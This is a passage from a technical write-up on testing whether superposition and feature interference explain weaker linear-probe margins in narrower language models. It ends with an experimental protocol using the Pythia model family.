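Layer C is harder to interpret because its margin falls by 20%, even though its small margin at baseline is mostly due to the weak component. Without the other noise, the margins in A and C would fall by the same factor, $\sqrt{2}$. A falling margin therefore shows that some interference is present, but not that interference explains the difference between two models. The variance along the probe is more informative, because each additional active feature adds 1/512 to it in layer A but only 1/4096 in layer C.

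Plotting the variance along the probe against the amount of added content is a better test than checking whether the spread grows as $\sqrt{k}$. Interference should produce a straight line whose slope measures the interference per unit of content. The line should be about eight times as steep at a width of 512 as at 4096. The other noise only moves the line up.

Normalisation can spoil this test. Many models rescale activations to a fixed length before each layer uses them. Vompa points out that this changes the signal and the interference by the same factor, so the margin stays the same. But rescaling changes both the distance and the spread. If unrelated features supply most of an activation's length, doubling the number of those features and then rescaling leaves the spread about the same and cuts the distance by 29%. A weaker individual component would produce the same result. The test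 should therefore use activations from before normalisation, with one scale factor for all conditions.

### Added text also changes attention

In a real model, putting unrelated sentences before the description of the teapot raises $k$, but it may also reduce the attention on the description. If that attention fell from 0.90 to 0.64, the individual component that reaches the last token would shrink by 29%, and so would the margin. Doubling the interference would shrink the margin by the same amount.

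*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how irrelevant text affects five models, including Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In its example, putting the sentence "Computers are useful." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1 nats, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. More irrelevant content lowers the score further, as we would expect from interference.

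Their analysis points mostly to attention instead. The information associated with "Germany" was effectively unchanged at that word's position. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, and the heads that the analysis linked to the damage moved some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. These heads wrote content related to "computers" at the last token, but their support for "Berlin" fell mainly because they contributed less information from the question, not because the irrelevant text lowered support for the answer directly.

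Separating the distance from the spread is the cheapest response to this problem. A loss of attention brings the centroids together, while interference widens the clouds. Two further controls are worth adding:

- **Matched filler.** Compare varied unrelated sentences with one neutral sentence repeated to the same length. Both take attention away from the description, but the repeated sentence activates fewer new features.
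- **Fixed attention.** Run the varied text with the attention weights from the filler run. Kukreja and colleagues used a similar control when they changed the content at one position and held the attention pattern fixed. Any extra spread then comes from what the heads copy and not from where they look.

Kukreja and colleagues also replaced the outputs of a middle block of heads at the last token with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost score, whereas blocking the same heads from reading the irrelevant text raised the score by at most 0.17 nats. Blocking attention to the irrelevant text is therefore not an adequate control, because other parts of the model have already responded to that text by the time these heads act.

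When the added text was helpful, replacing outputs wholesale removed 45% to 87% of its benefit. The replacement restores the original computation but doesn't show whether attention or interference had disturbed it.

The added sentences also have to vary between texts, since a fixed sentence shifts every activation by a similar amount and creates little spread. They shouldn't mention kitchens, because a sentence about a saucepan would move a teapot's activation towards the saucepans even in a layer with perfectly orthogonal features.

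### Removing the interference

If interference causes the small margin, removing the interference should restore the margin. Gong (2026) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, using 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In the N-back task, a model sees a sequence of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. Models often make mistakes when the same letter appeared $N-1$ or $N+1$ places earlier.

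Gong measured performance by $d'$, the distance between the model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. It is twice the average normalised margin, except that it describes the model's own answers instead of a probe's. A simplified version of Gong's formula is

$$d' = \frac{\text{signal} + \text{bias from other letters}}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance due to the competing letters and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance due to everything else.

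Gong averaged the activations for each of 20 letters to find where the models represent letters. The averages span 19 dimensions. Removing half of every competing letter's component in those dimensions, at every layer, raised $d'$ in 42 of 43 cases, by a median of 0.60. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 0.03. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads, which would help if attention were going to the wrong place, added only 0.05.

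This is good causal evidence of interference, but it isn't evidence of superposition. The competing letters interfere because they use the same letter directions as the target. An "r" in the wrong place looks like an "r" in the right place even if all 20 letters have perpendicular directions. Interference between different features with overlapping directions would need a separate test.

The trend with size also runs against the simplest version of the conjecture. Removing the competing letters helped larger models more, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between size and improvement. But an absolute improvement in $d'$ is a poor measure of how much interference a model has. If interference supplies the same share of the noise in two models, removing it multiplies both values of $d'$ by the same factor, so the better model gains more. Without the bias term, the share of the variance that comes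 from interference is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\text{margin before removal}}{\text{margin after removal}}\right)^2$$

for complete removal. In the artificial case this gives 91% for layer A, 0% for layer B and 55% for layer C, which are the correct values.

On 2-back, the models' answers also failed to reflect information that their activations contained. The answers separated matches from misplaced letters with a median AUC of 0.63, while a linear probe on the activations reached 1.00. But a model may not use information that a probe can read, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

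For teapots, the method of removal matters. Deleting a fixed set of directions from the activation being probed can't help an ideal linear probe, because the probe could already give those directions zero weight. It may still help a probe with too few training texts, which makes an improvement hard to interpret. (Gong's removal acted on the other letters' positions before the model combined them, so it doesn't have this problem.)

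A better method is to estimate each unrelated feature's value on a text and subtract its contribution, $f_j w_j$. This removes the interference but leaves the part of the teapot's component that lies along $w_j$. Subtraction helps the best linear probe only when the features are too crowded for the probe to avoid them all. If the unrelated features fit into dimensions that identity doesn't need, the probe already ignores them. As a control, one can subtract contributions estimated from a different text, which have a similar size but don't match the interference in the activation.

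### Linear and sparse decoders

Estimating the values of the unrelated features requires a sparse decoder. Orthogonal matching pursuit, one of the methods Vompa lists, is a simple example. Given a dictionary of feature directions, it finds the direction that best matches the activation. It then fits the values of all the directions found so far, subtracts their contribution from the activation and repeats the search on what is left. After enough steps, the activation is a sum of a few known features plus a remainder.

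The dictionary would probably come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the SAE's latents are not a good substitute for the search. Vompa argues that a standard SAE has much the same limits as a linear probe, because it reads every feature in a single linear step followed by a simple non-linearity. If a model packs its features too densely for a linear decoder, a standard SAE could miss them too. Comparing a probe with SAE latents may therefore show no difference even when comparing it with a sparse decoder would.

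A sparse decoder can also do well without identifying the directions that the model uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish identifying these directions from being able to read a feature's values. A wrong dictionary with enough entries may reconstruct activations accurately, so a random dictionary of the same size is a useful baseline. The same linear probe should read the activations before and after subtraction, so that the second test doesn't gain from having more inputs.

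This design also distinguishes superposition from a non-linear code. If the feature is in superposition, a linear probe should improve after the subtraction. In a non-linear code, teapots might sit at +1 and −1 with saucepans at 0. Subtracting unrelated features won't bring the two groups of teapots together, so a linear probe should still fail, but a small neural network trained on the original activations should succeed.

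A failure to improve after subtraction is weaker evidence. With $k = 50$ active features out of $d = 20{,}000$, $k \ln(d/k)$ is about 300. A sparse decoder usually needs around twice that many dimensions, so a 512-dimensional layer may be too narrow even for a good one. Interference would then be severe, but subtracting it wouldn't help much.

The criterion for success also affects how many features a layer appears to hold. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a toy network with no non-linearity to store 100 features in two dimensions. The training loss counted only one target feature per example and ignored false readings on the others. The network gave every feature a direction, and when features were activated one at a time, the correct output was the highest for 31 of them.

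Commenters objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, since the difficult part is reading features with little error. They have a point, because testing one feature at a time removes interference from the test. Choosing the right item from a list is a legitimate task for identity, but the texts must contain other active features, and both models must choose from the same list.

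### Changing the width and matching the items

Randomly projecting a wide model's activations to the narrow model's width shows how much losing dimensions could reduce the probe margin. The result works best as a reference, because the projection creates interference of its own. If the projected wide model still has a larger margin than the narrow one, the narrow model has probably lost something besides dimensions, such as the length of its individual components. If the narrow model has the larger margin, its training may have arranged the features better than a random projection does. Equal margins would be compatible with superposition, but a weak component could produce the same value by coincidence.

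The most direct experiment is to train models that differ only in width. Houghton and colleagues did this with small networks and artificial languages, but real language models in the same family usually differ in depth and parameter count as well. Even a controlled change in width affects how much a model learns from the same data. A narrow model may need more examples to learn what a colander is, so its failure to identify one could reflect too little training data rather than limited capacity.

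One way to separate superposition from slower learning is to compare the narrow and wide models twice, once after the same number of training tokens and once at checkpoints with the same loss. If the narrow model has a smaller margin only after the same number of tokens, slower learning is the likelier cause. Widening the narrow model's MLPs can also match the wide model's parameter count. Several random starts are necessary in either case, because two models with the same design won't have identical margins.

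Matching items by frequency takes much less work. One would compare the models on the same items, separately for rare, moderately common and very common ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* counted how often subjects and objects occur together, and one could do the same for "colander" and words such as "drain" or "pasta". If the small model does worse only on rare items, it may not have learned them. But toy models under superposition also drop rare features first, so this pattern doesn't rule out limited capacity. A deficit that persists for very common items is more useful because missing knowledge is unlikely to explain it.

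A small model may need more examples than a large one to learn the same item, so frequency alone doesn't show that every model knows it. A separate test should confirm that every model can tell the items apart. A choice between two descriptions is better than asking for the name, which would exclude most items for the smallest models, as the naming study found.

### A minimal protocol for one model family

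Pythia is a good choice because its models share a tokeniser and were trained on the same text in the same order. Its 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models also share a width of 2048 but differ in depth, so width can't explain a difference between them.

1. **Choose the models.** Use Pythia 70M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, whose widths are 512, 1024, 2048, 2048 and 4096. Don't round the weights below the precision of the released models, and check a subset of texts at full precision.
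2. **Choose the items.** Take ten categories with four common items each, and write 250 descriptions of each item without its name. Count how often the items occur in the training data, and set aside those that any model fails to tell apart in a choice between two descriptions.
3. **End every text with the same token.** Vicidomini found that without the final full stop, statements were distinguishable even at the input layer, before any processing. The average difference between probe and axis also fell from 0.094 to 0.016, because the last token was then the answer itself.
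4. **Measure the baseline.** At several relative depths, record activations at the last token and averaged over the description. Report the distance between items relative to the distance between categories, using two separate batches to remove the noise in the centroids. Also report the held-out spread and the normalised margin.
5. **Add content.** Put one, two or four unrelated sentences before each description, and prepare filler versions of the same lengths. Use the same added sentences for every item in a category. Keep the probe from the baseline texts, recentre each condition, and run the varied texts both normally and with the attention weights from the filler versions.
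6. **Remove interference.** Estimate the contributions of unrelated features with a sparse decoder, subtract them, and train and test the same kind of probe again. Repeat with contributions taken from other texts, and with a random dictionary.

This comes to 10,000 descriptions, each in ten versions, or 100,000 short runs per model before the sparse decoding, which is feasible for models of this size. The number of items is the limiting factor, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling items within categories.

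Superposition is the best explanation if the relative distance between items stays constant across the models and the spread grows faster with added content in the narrower ones, at a rate roughly proportional to $1/m$. Subtracting the matching contributions should also restore more of the margin in the narrow models than in the wide ones. If the relative distance falls with model size but the growth in spread doesn't change, a weak or unlearned individual component is more likely. A difference between the 1B and 1.4B models as large as the one between the 410M and 1B models would count against any explanation based on width.

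Even the first outcome would not establish how many features Pythia 70M stores. To show that it stores more features than it has dimensions, one would have to find more than 512 features that vary independently and show that a single decoder, fixed in advance, can recover them all on new texts.
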